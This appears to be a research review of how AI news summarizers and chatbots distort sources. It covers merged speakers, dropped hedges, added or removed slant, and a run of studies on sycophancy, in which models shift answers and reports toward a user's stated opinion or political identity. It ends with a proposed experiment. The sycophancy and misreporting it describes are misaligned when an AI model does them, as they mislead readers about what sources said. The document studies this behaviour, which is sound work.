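Xia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Edge. Edge usually introduces its summaries as clear and concise, but sometimes it replaces "concise" with "neutral". It did so for 6.6% of the articles that favored Republicans and 1.9% of those that favored Democrats. The researchers also give an example in which Comet wrote that an article "argues that" blaming Trump for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses whether" Trump is responsible. Edge's wording presents the author's position as a topic, although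 Edge did go on to report part of the argument.

Chrome and Comet removed praise of the two parties about equally often, so their imbalance is almost entirely in how they treat criticism. The cleanest test would use invented articles that are identical except that the parties' names are swapped. A browser that still removed more praise from the Republican version would be biased, since differences in the articles' structure could no longer explain the result.

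### Merged speakers and lost hedges

The browsers also made mistakes about who had said what. Xia and colleagues read 90 summaries closely and found that the article contradicted or did not fully support 163 of the 880 sentences. The largest group of these, 51 sentences, contained attribution errors.

Attribution errors often arose when a browser's summary combined two speakers to save space, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". In one article, a rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would carry out raids before dawn in Chicago, while local officials said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary attributed the advocate's full prediction to both. This made the prediction look better supported than it was, because readers are more likely to believe a detail that officials seem to have confirmed. A check of how certain each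 speaker sounds could easily miss this kind of error.

Some summaries were also more alarming than their articles. The browsers introduced fear when summarizing 11.7% of the articles that had none, about five times the rate for anger. The researchers read 70 articles whose summaries all showed this change, and found that the summaries had usually made a claim shorter and more direct, with weaker hedging. One MSNBC article devoted 20 paragraphs to whether Americans would receive promised "DOGE dividend" checks, and quoted both sides. The summaries opened with the claim that the checks would almost certainly never arrive. The inflated certainty measured in laboratory tests can therefore make a story feel more threatening, even if the browser adds no emotional words.

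### Why the audits seem to disagree

The difference between the chatbots and the browsers more likely comes from their tasks than from the companies that made them, since Google, Microsoft and Perplexity made three of the four chatbots and all three browsers. It therefore does not show that chatbots in general add opinions and browsers remove them. An assistant that answers "Is Orbán a dictator?" has to choose sources and reach some sort of conclusion, and may add its own judgments in doing so. A browser that summarizes one article can report the conclusion already in it.

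The journalists had to report opinions that an assistant had added, but had no rating for opinions it had weakened. They could mark an answer down for lack of context if it left out a viewpoint altogether, as Copilot's did when it reported only one side of a Czech radio debate about Chinese exports. The change from "savage" to "drastic" was noticed because it happened inside quotation marks, and the same change in a paraphrase might have gone unrecorded.

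The sources differed too. Public broadcasters try to keep opinions out of their own news reports, so their articles contain few of the author's own opinions for an assistant to remove. The browser audit deliberately included partisan outlets. On neutral sources, the two audits had similar results. Journalists found significant editorialization in about 6% of assistant answers that used the broadcasters' content, and browsers added a slant to about 5% of neutral articles. These figures measure different things and the match is partly luck, but they aren't evidence that browsers are much less prone than assistants to adding opinions.

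The remaining differences are in the raters and the dates. Journalists protecting their employer's reputation may have noticed a single loaded adjective that a judge scoring a whole text would ignore. The browsers ran models from 2026, and newer chatbots might editorialize less if the drop in the BBC's figures was real. Having journalists rate a sample of the browser summaries and running the slant classifier on the chatbots' answers would show how much each difference matters.

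### What a faithful report should preserve

The audits also differ in what counts as a good result. Xia and colleagues treat less slant and less anger as improvements. They argue that partisan news increases hostility between parties, and that negative news lowers people's well-being and drives some away from politics. But they acknowledge that tone and emphasis tell readers how urgent or important a journalist thinks an event is, and that summaries without them reflect the journalist's intentions less well. They did not test how the summaries affect readers.

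A summary that removes a writer's anger loses information if the goal is to be faithful to the speaker. Readers learn from Graham's "savage" how the union saw the pay cuts and perhaps how hard it would fight them. The objection is that this goal makes a summarizer repeat every exaggeration and insult, and people who ask for a summary may want to know what happened more than how the writer felt about it.

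Journalistic impartiality is a different standard from fidelity, but the two conflict less than one might expect. An impartial reporter keeps their own opinions out of a story but can report other people's, including furious ones. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sets out what a good answer should look like, therefore asks assistants to convey opinions accurately and say whose they are. Quotations must contain the speaker's exact words in the same order. An assistant may also add its own judgment if it marks the judgment clearly.

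A third standard, correcting false claims, can conflict with fidelity. One article in the browser audit gave the wrong title for a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US health official, and a summary gave the right one. The researchers counted that sentence as inaccurate because it contradicted the article, though the correct title would be more useful to a reader who wanted to buy the book. Leaving a claim uncorrected can also do harm. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but handled context so poorly that they subtly legitimized conspiracy theories.

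The toolkit doesn't fully settle this. It defines accuracy both as agreement with the known truth and as faithfulness to the cited source, and these definitions conflict when the source is wrong. Under the toolkit, assistants should also convey the level of certainty that is "warranted", which may not be the level the speaker expressed. For example, a researcher might say that a drug "definitely works" after one small trial.

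An invented example shows how the three standards apply. A columnist writes, "This shameful bill will leave 50,000 families hungry", but the official estimate is 5,000. A summary could say:

1. The columnist calls the bill shameful and says that it will leave 50,000 families hungry.
2. The bill may affect food budgets for some families.
3. The columnist calls the bill shameful and says that it will leave 50,000 families hungry. The official estimate is 5,000.

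The first version is faithful and impartial but doesn't correct the false number. The second removes the columnist's argument along with the number, and would probably score very well for neutrality. The third meets all three standards because it keeps the correction separate from the columnist's words.

The third version works only if the summarizer is right about the estimate. It can also become unfair if a model corrects some speakers more readily than others, which is a real risk because models report claims they reject much less faithfully than claims they accept. But the reader can see and check the correction, which isn't possible when the summarizer silently changes the number or drops the claim.

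How much of a writer's opinion a summary should keep also depends on the type of article. A loaded adjective in a news report is often incidental, and a summary may serve the reader better without it. In an opinion column, the writer's judgment is the main content. A browser that summarizes both in the same neutral tone will improve on some of the reports but omit the main point of many columns.

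## Sycophancy and the effect of who said it

One possible reason a model changes a researcher's "may" to "does" is sycophancy, a model's tendency to move toward the view of the person it is talking to. For example, a model might report that a drug works, when the researcher wrote only that it may, because the user hoped it would.

Sycophancy can't explain most of the shifts in the rewriting experiments, because most of the models inflated certainty even though the prompts usually didn't reveal what the user thought. But users often do reveal their views, for example when they ask about politics or their own health, and sycophancy could then cause further shifts.

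### Four effects that look alike

Suppose that a model reports the drug researcher's tentative statement as "The researcher discovered that the drug slows memory loss." Any of these could have happened:

- The user had written "I'm convinced this drug works", and the model moved the report toward that view. This is sycophancy.
- The prompt called the researcher a world expert, and the model took the claim as settled for that reason. This is deference to a source.
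- The user had asked for a summary to help the drug's maker in court. This is advocacy, and the model was doing what the user asked.
- The user had said nothing of the kind, and the model misreported the researcher anyway.

The sentence is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Training a model not to defer to its users would help only with sycophancy.

Most experiments on sycophancy and deference look at the model's own answers. The experimenter asks a question, adds somebody's opinion and counts how often the answer changes. This shows whose opinions influence the model's answers, but not whether those opinions also change how it reports what other people said. A model could wrongly agree with the user that a drug works and still report, correctly, that a researcher was unsure.

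### "I believe" and "they believe"

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions, each with an added opinion that named a wrong answer. When the opinion was worded "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the named answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

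Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an authority made almost no difference, with agreement varying by at most 4.4% within any model. The models were more sycophantic, by 13.6% on average, when the user stated an opinion in the first person than when the prompt attributed the same opinion to someone else, as in "A professor of computer science... and they believe". The third-person prompts also described that person's expertise, so nobody has shown the same gap for a bare "they believe".

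One related test does ask for a very simple report. A user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks "Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, even if the statement is false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) put such questions to 24 models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. Newer models recognized a third person's false belief 95% of the time but the user's own only 62.6%.

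This is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. The models probably answered no because they were correcting the statement, which the user had not asked them to do. Few people ask what they believe, so it might be reasonable to treat the question as a request for a fact-check. The high score for third persons is encouraging for reported speech, but repeating a belief from the previous sentence is much easier than summarizing an article.

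### Is the user special?

An opinion is also evidence, so moving toward someone's opinion is not always a fault. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared three versions of each prompt, in which nobody, a named stranger or the user predicts a particular outcome. The questions were uncertain, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. The model gave a probability *p*, which the researchers converted to log odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

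The change from no opinion to the stranger's opinion shows how far the model moves toward anyone's view. The further change from the stranger to the user is the part that Atwell and colleagues count as sycophancy:

| Model | Shift toward a stranger's view | Extra shift when the view is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
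| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra shift was statistically significant in every model, but its size varied widely. If GPT-4o mini started at 50%, a stranger's opinion would move it to about 58% and the user's opinion would move it to about 60%. Without the stranger for comparison, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy. A stranger's opinion had no effect on the smallest Llama model, but the user's would move it from 50% to roughly 75%.

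The subtraction isn't perfect. A user may know more about the situation than a stranger does, which would make some of the extra shift reasonable. But a user who mentions only one stranger's opinion may be hinting at their own, so some of the shift toward the stranger could also be sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model to give probabilities consistent with its other estimates. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift toward the stranger rose from about zero to 0.66. In this case the training mostly replaced sycophancy with deference to other people, which is undesirable in a model that reports what other people said.

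Larger, more recent models respond to the quality of a source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, had different sources endorse the same wrong answer to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed the models more than the user did, and the user swayed them more than a neutral third party did. When the prompt included the sources' past accuracy, the models followed more accurate sources more often. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that adopted one of them usually chose the source's.

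Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were seeking approval. They told the models in some prompts that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's mistaken view shifted the answers about equally in both cases, which counts against the idea that a model agrees to please the reader. But in both cases they also told the models that only factual correctness would affect the score, which could have weakened any effect of the audience.

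The paper concludes that sycophancy is largely a useful behavior gone wrong, that of revising an answer in light of new information. The models' scores fit this. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected correct ones. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them defer less to credible sources.

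That trade-off could matter for summaries, because a summarizer has to report what the source says even when the model's training suggests otherwise. Models already report claims less faithfully when they reject them than when they accept them. Reducing sycophancy by making a model less likely to change its position might make this worse, though nobody appears to have tested it.

### From "you learned" to "someone said"

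A report's readers need to know whether a claim is established or hearsay. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested whether models treat the two differently. Each item described a scene and asked how likely some statement about it was. The model then received one more piece of information for or against the statement. Half the prompts introduced this information with "Here is something else you learned" and the other half with "Someone said that".

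Let *p*ₛ be the model's probability after the supporting information and *p*ₐ its probability after the information against. The average movement in the expected direction is

*s* = (*p*ₛ − *p*ₐ) ÷ 2.

The model's initial probability cancels out. If a model's probability is 80% after supporting information and 40% after opposing information, *s* is 20 points. If hearsay wording changes these to 76% and 44%, *s* falls to 16, so the effect of the wording is 4 points.

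Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings. With "you learned", the average movement was between 16.1 and 28.9 points. "Someone said" reduced it by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the combinations. For the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 4B, the difference was too small to tell whether the phrase increased or reduced movement.

Hearsay also made probabilities move the wrong way more often in all seven configurations for which Jhang compares the two wordings. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, these reversals rose from 19 of 240 updates (7.9%) to 30 (12.5%).

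Giving hearsay less weight would explain a smaller shift in the models' probabilities, but not a shift in the opposite direction. One explanation comes from pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Someone who knows that a shop is closed normally says "The shop is closed." If a speaker instead says "Someone said that the shop is closed," they use more words and don't vouch for the claim, so a listener may suspect that they doubt it. A model that has learned this inference from human writing might treat the report as evidence that the shop is open.

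In an extreme example from Jhang, the new information in a scene about two college football players was that the players were all 10 years old. One Gemma model's probability fell from 80% to 0% when this was presented as something learned, but rose to 100% when it was presented as something someone said. The model seems to have rejected the remark as absurd, but it may instead have reasoned that the speaker was joking or insulting the players. Jhang offers the second as a rival explanation, and the data don't show which is right.

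Some of the reversals could also be noise. Each probability came from a separate request, and the two small models that Jhang ran locally gave answers that differed by 8 to 10 points on average when asked the same thing twice. If hearsay brings the true movement closer to zero, random variation will push more answers past zero. This explanation is less convincing for Sonnet 5.5, whose results barely changed when requests were repeated.

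The two wordings also differ in more than whether they mention a speaker. "Learned" is a factive verb, so the first wording guarantees that the information is true, while the second attributes it to an anonymous source. Jhang did not include the bare statement, such as "The players are all 10 years old," which would be averral. Comparing it with "someone said" would show the effect of attribution alone.

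Even so, hearsay kept at least 63% of the effect of established information in every configuration. A model that gives a rumor most of the weight it gives a fact might also tend to omit "someone said" from a summary, but this experiment measured only probabilities. It also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would give the rumor less weight.

### Sentence form as a rival explanation

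Changing who holds an opinion usually also changes the sentence, and models are sensitive to sentence form. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four small models how much they agreed with 239 policy statements and with rewritten versions of them. Some rewrites kept the meaning, such as making the sentence passive or turning "Organizers should be able to request a certificate" into "What organizers should be able to request is a certificate".

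These harmless changes typically moved a model's agreement by about half a point to just over one point on a seven-point scale, more than repeating the same prompt did. Larger models shifted less. Part of any difference between "I believe" and "they believe" could therefore come from the form of the sentence rather than the user. Using several phrasings of each condition, as Shapira and colleagues did, should reduce this problem.

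The researchers also used a form of causal tracing to find where in the model the change happens. They saved the model's internal activations while it processed the original statement, then inserted them one at a time while it processed the rewrite. If an inserted activation restores the original answer, it carries information that the answer depends on. Activations from the middle and late layers restored the answer best. Some of this effect is unavoidable, because an activation inserted just before the answer replaces nearly everything that determines it.

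Wang and colleagues found that a user's opinion also overrides the model's answer fairly late, at around layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The two effects may still have different mechanisms, since much of a model's decision-making shows up in those layers. Neither experiment varied reporting verbs or looked at how a model words a report.

### Summaries for one side of a case

The best evidence on how a reader's role affects an actual summary comes from law. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each prompt either told the model to write as a judge, a prosecutor, a defense attorney or an attorney for one side of a private dispute, or gave it no role.

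Model judges listed the facts and legal arguments in each decision and marked which ones helped the defense. They then checked which ones each summary included. The score is the share of helpful points included minus the share of unhelpful ones. For criminal cases, the two judges gave these scores, in percentage points:

| Role | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o) | Reasoning (DeepSeek) |
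|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defense attorney | 1.2 | 4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |

The legal reasoning included in the summaries varied with the assigned role, and the defense summaries were the least tilted against the defendant. The choice of facts matched the roles less closely. Summaries written without a role included facts slightly more favorable to the defense than the defense attorney's summaries did, but the scores varied so much between combinations of models that these differences may mean little. In the private disputes, the two judges often disagreed about which side the facts favored.

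Human readers saw a much bigger difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They considered all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. A gap of a few percentage points in the facts can hardly explain that. The readers were probably responding to the arguments and the wording, where a change from "may have" to "did" would appear. Cho and colleagues did not measure hedges or other certainty language, which they leave to future research.

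None of this shows sycophancy, because the prompts asked for advocacy. They told the defense attorney to summarize the arguments that support the client and then refute likely counterarguments. This called for a one-sided summary, although the attorney still needs an accurate account of what the court decided.

Cho and colleagues worry that a model could infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant its summaries without being asked. That would be much closer to sycophancy, and harder for the user to notice. They could test for it by asking for the same ordinary summary each time and changing only a line that mentions the user's job.

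### Political identity and contested words

Political experiments vary the information a model is given about its user, but they measure the model's own opinions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, wrote 450 short news items, each with some facts that support the left and some that support the right. In one, stricter air quality standards are followed by a 22% rise in investment in renewable energy and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. Thirteen models commented on each item in up to 200 words. The prompts paired the same item with a description of the user's political group, a paragraph of the user's opinion, both or neither.

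Three model judges then marked whether each comment was one-sided. The results, in percent of comments, were:

| What the prompt revealed | Left out one side's facts or arguments | Treated one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 18 |
| Political identity | 20 | 30 |
| Opinion | 28 | 38 |
| Both | 39 | 49 |

If models summarized news in the same way, a user who opposed regulation would get an accurate summary that covered the compliance costs but might omit the investment. But the prompt asked each model for its opinion of the news, and an opinion is allowed to be selective. The user's paragraph also used the facts in the item to argue for one side, so a model may have become one-sided by responding to that argument, regardless of who made it.

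The models that shifted toward views associated with a user's identity were often not the ones that shifted toward the user's stated opinions. Kimi K2.5 moved strongly toward the views it associated with the user's political group but away from opinions the user stated outright. Llama 3.3 70B responded more than any other model to stated opinions and was among the least affected by identity. A test of reports that used only stated opinions could therefore wrongly pass Kimi K2.5.

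Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions with different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. When a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, answers for the two labels differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale.

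Not every such change is sycophantic. "Illegal" implies something about a person's conduct that "undocumented" does not, so a model may be answering a slightly different question. In reported speech, the user's words can also conflict with the source's. If a user asks for a summary of what a politician said about "illegal immigrants", but the politician said "undocumented migrants" throughout, a summary that uses the user's term makes the politician appear to have used it. Using "the reform" in a summary of a critic's views similarly attributes the government's word to the critic. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured only the models' own positions, so their results don't show how often this happens.

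### Does preference training cause both faults?

Earlier research found that the people who rate answers for preference training favor answers that agree with the user. If they also favor answers that sound certain, the same training could produce both sycophancy and inflated certainty.

But no study has shown that preference training makes models overstate the certainty of ordinary findings when they rewrite them. The evidence on confident answers, and on Tulu 3's reports of claims it rejects, is consistent with this account but doesn't test it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues likewise say that their design can't identify which stage of training caused the political shifts.

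Sycophancy may not need preference training. Two of the seven models Wang and colleagues tested, OPT and Pythia, were trained only to predict text, and both agreed with the user's wrong answers. They may simply have repeated an answer that had just appeared in the prompt. Preference training could still strengthen this tendency. Models also agree when the user won't see the answer, but that doesn't rule out an effect of preference training, because a tendency learned from ratings can persist when nobody is rating.

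The few available comparisons don't show the two faults occurring in the same models, as one might expect if they had one cause. Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest toward users' stated opinions, but when it rewrote single scientific findings, it lowered certainty about as often as it raised it. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least toward other people's opinions in BASIL, but it inflated about half of the findings it rewrote as news. A model's own support for a finding didn't predict inflation either. However, these are only two models, measured on unrelated tasks, and a company may have trained specifically against sycophancy without addressing certainty. A shared cause is still possible, but the support for it so far is indirect.

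Running the rewriting tasks on Tulu 3's intermediate versions would help test whether raters' preferences cause certainty inflation, especially if each version also answered questions with a user's opinion added. If certainty inflation and sycophancy both jumped after preference training, the argument would be much stronger. If inflation was already present before preference training, raters' preferences could not be its original cause.

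### A direct test

No published study appears to have tested whether a user's view changes how a model reports a third person. The experiment would be fairly simple. Every prompt would contain the same source statement and the same instruction, such as "Report what the researcher said in one sentence." Only one added line would vary. The main explanations predict different changes in the certainty of the report:

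| Added line | If the model is sycophantic | If any opinion influences it | If it misreports regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm convinced this drug works." | rises | rises | no change |
| "I doubt this drug works." | falls | falls | no change |
| "My neighbor is convinced this drug works." | little change | rises | no change |
| "I'm reading this on a train." | no change | no change | no change |

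"No change" means no change from a prompt without the added line. A model that misreports regardless of the added line would turn "may" into "does" in every row. The line about the train is there to test whether any extra text affects the wording. Replacing the opinion with a political identity would detect models like Kimi K2.5.

The main comparison would be between the reports for the convinced user and the doubtful one. Both come from the same source statement, so its certainty cancels out, as the starting probability does in Jhang's measure. A judge could compare the two reports in both orders, without seeing what the user had said. The source statements should be moderately certain, so that the reports can express more or less certainty than the source.

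The experimenters would have to score the reporting verb, the hedges, the attribution and the omissions separately, because measuring certainty alone would not be enough. A model might please a doubtful user by writing that the researcher "claimed" the drug may work, which adds distance without changing the certainty. It might please a convinced user by leaving out the size of the trial, or by dropping the researcher and stating the effect as fact. The experimenters should also include some claims that the model accepts and some that it rejects, since a user's doubt may have more effect when the model already disagrees with the source.

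A small test would be enough. Suppose 200 source statements produce 60 pairs of reports that differ in certainty, and the convinced user gets the firmer report in 40 of them. If the user's view had no effect, the convinced user would get the firmer report in at least 40 of the 60 pairs only about once in 150 tries.

Some adaptation to the user is legitimate, and the test should not count it as sycophancy. A user who says "I'm worried about side effects" can reasonably expect the summary to include more about side effects. A user who says "I'm convinced this drug works" is not requesting anything, and the statement contains no new information about what the researcher said.
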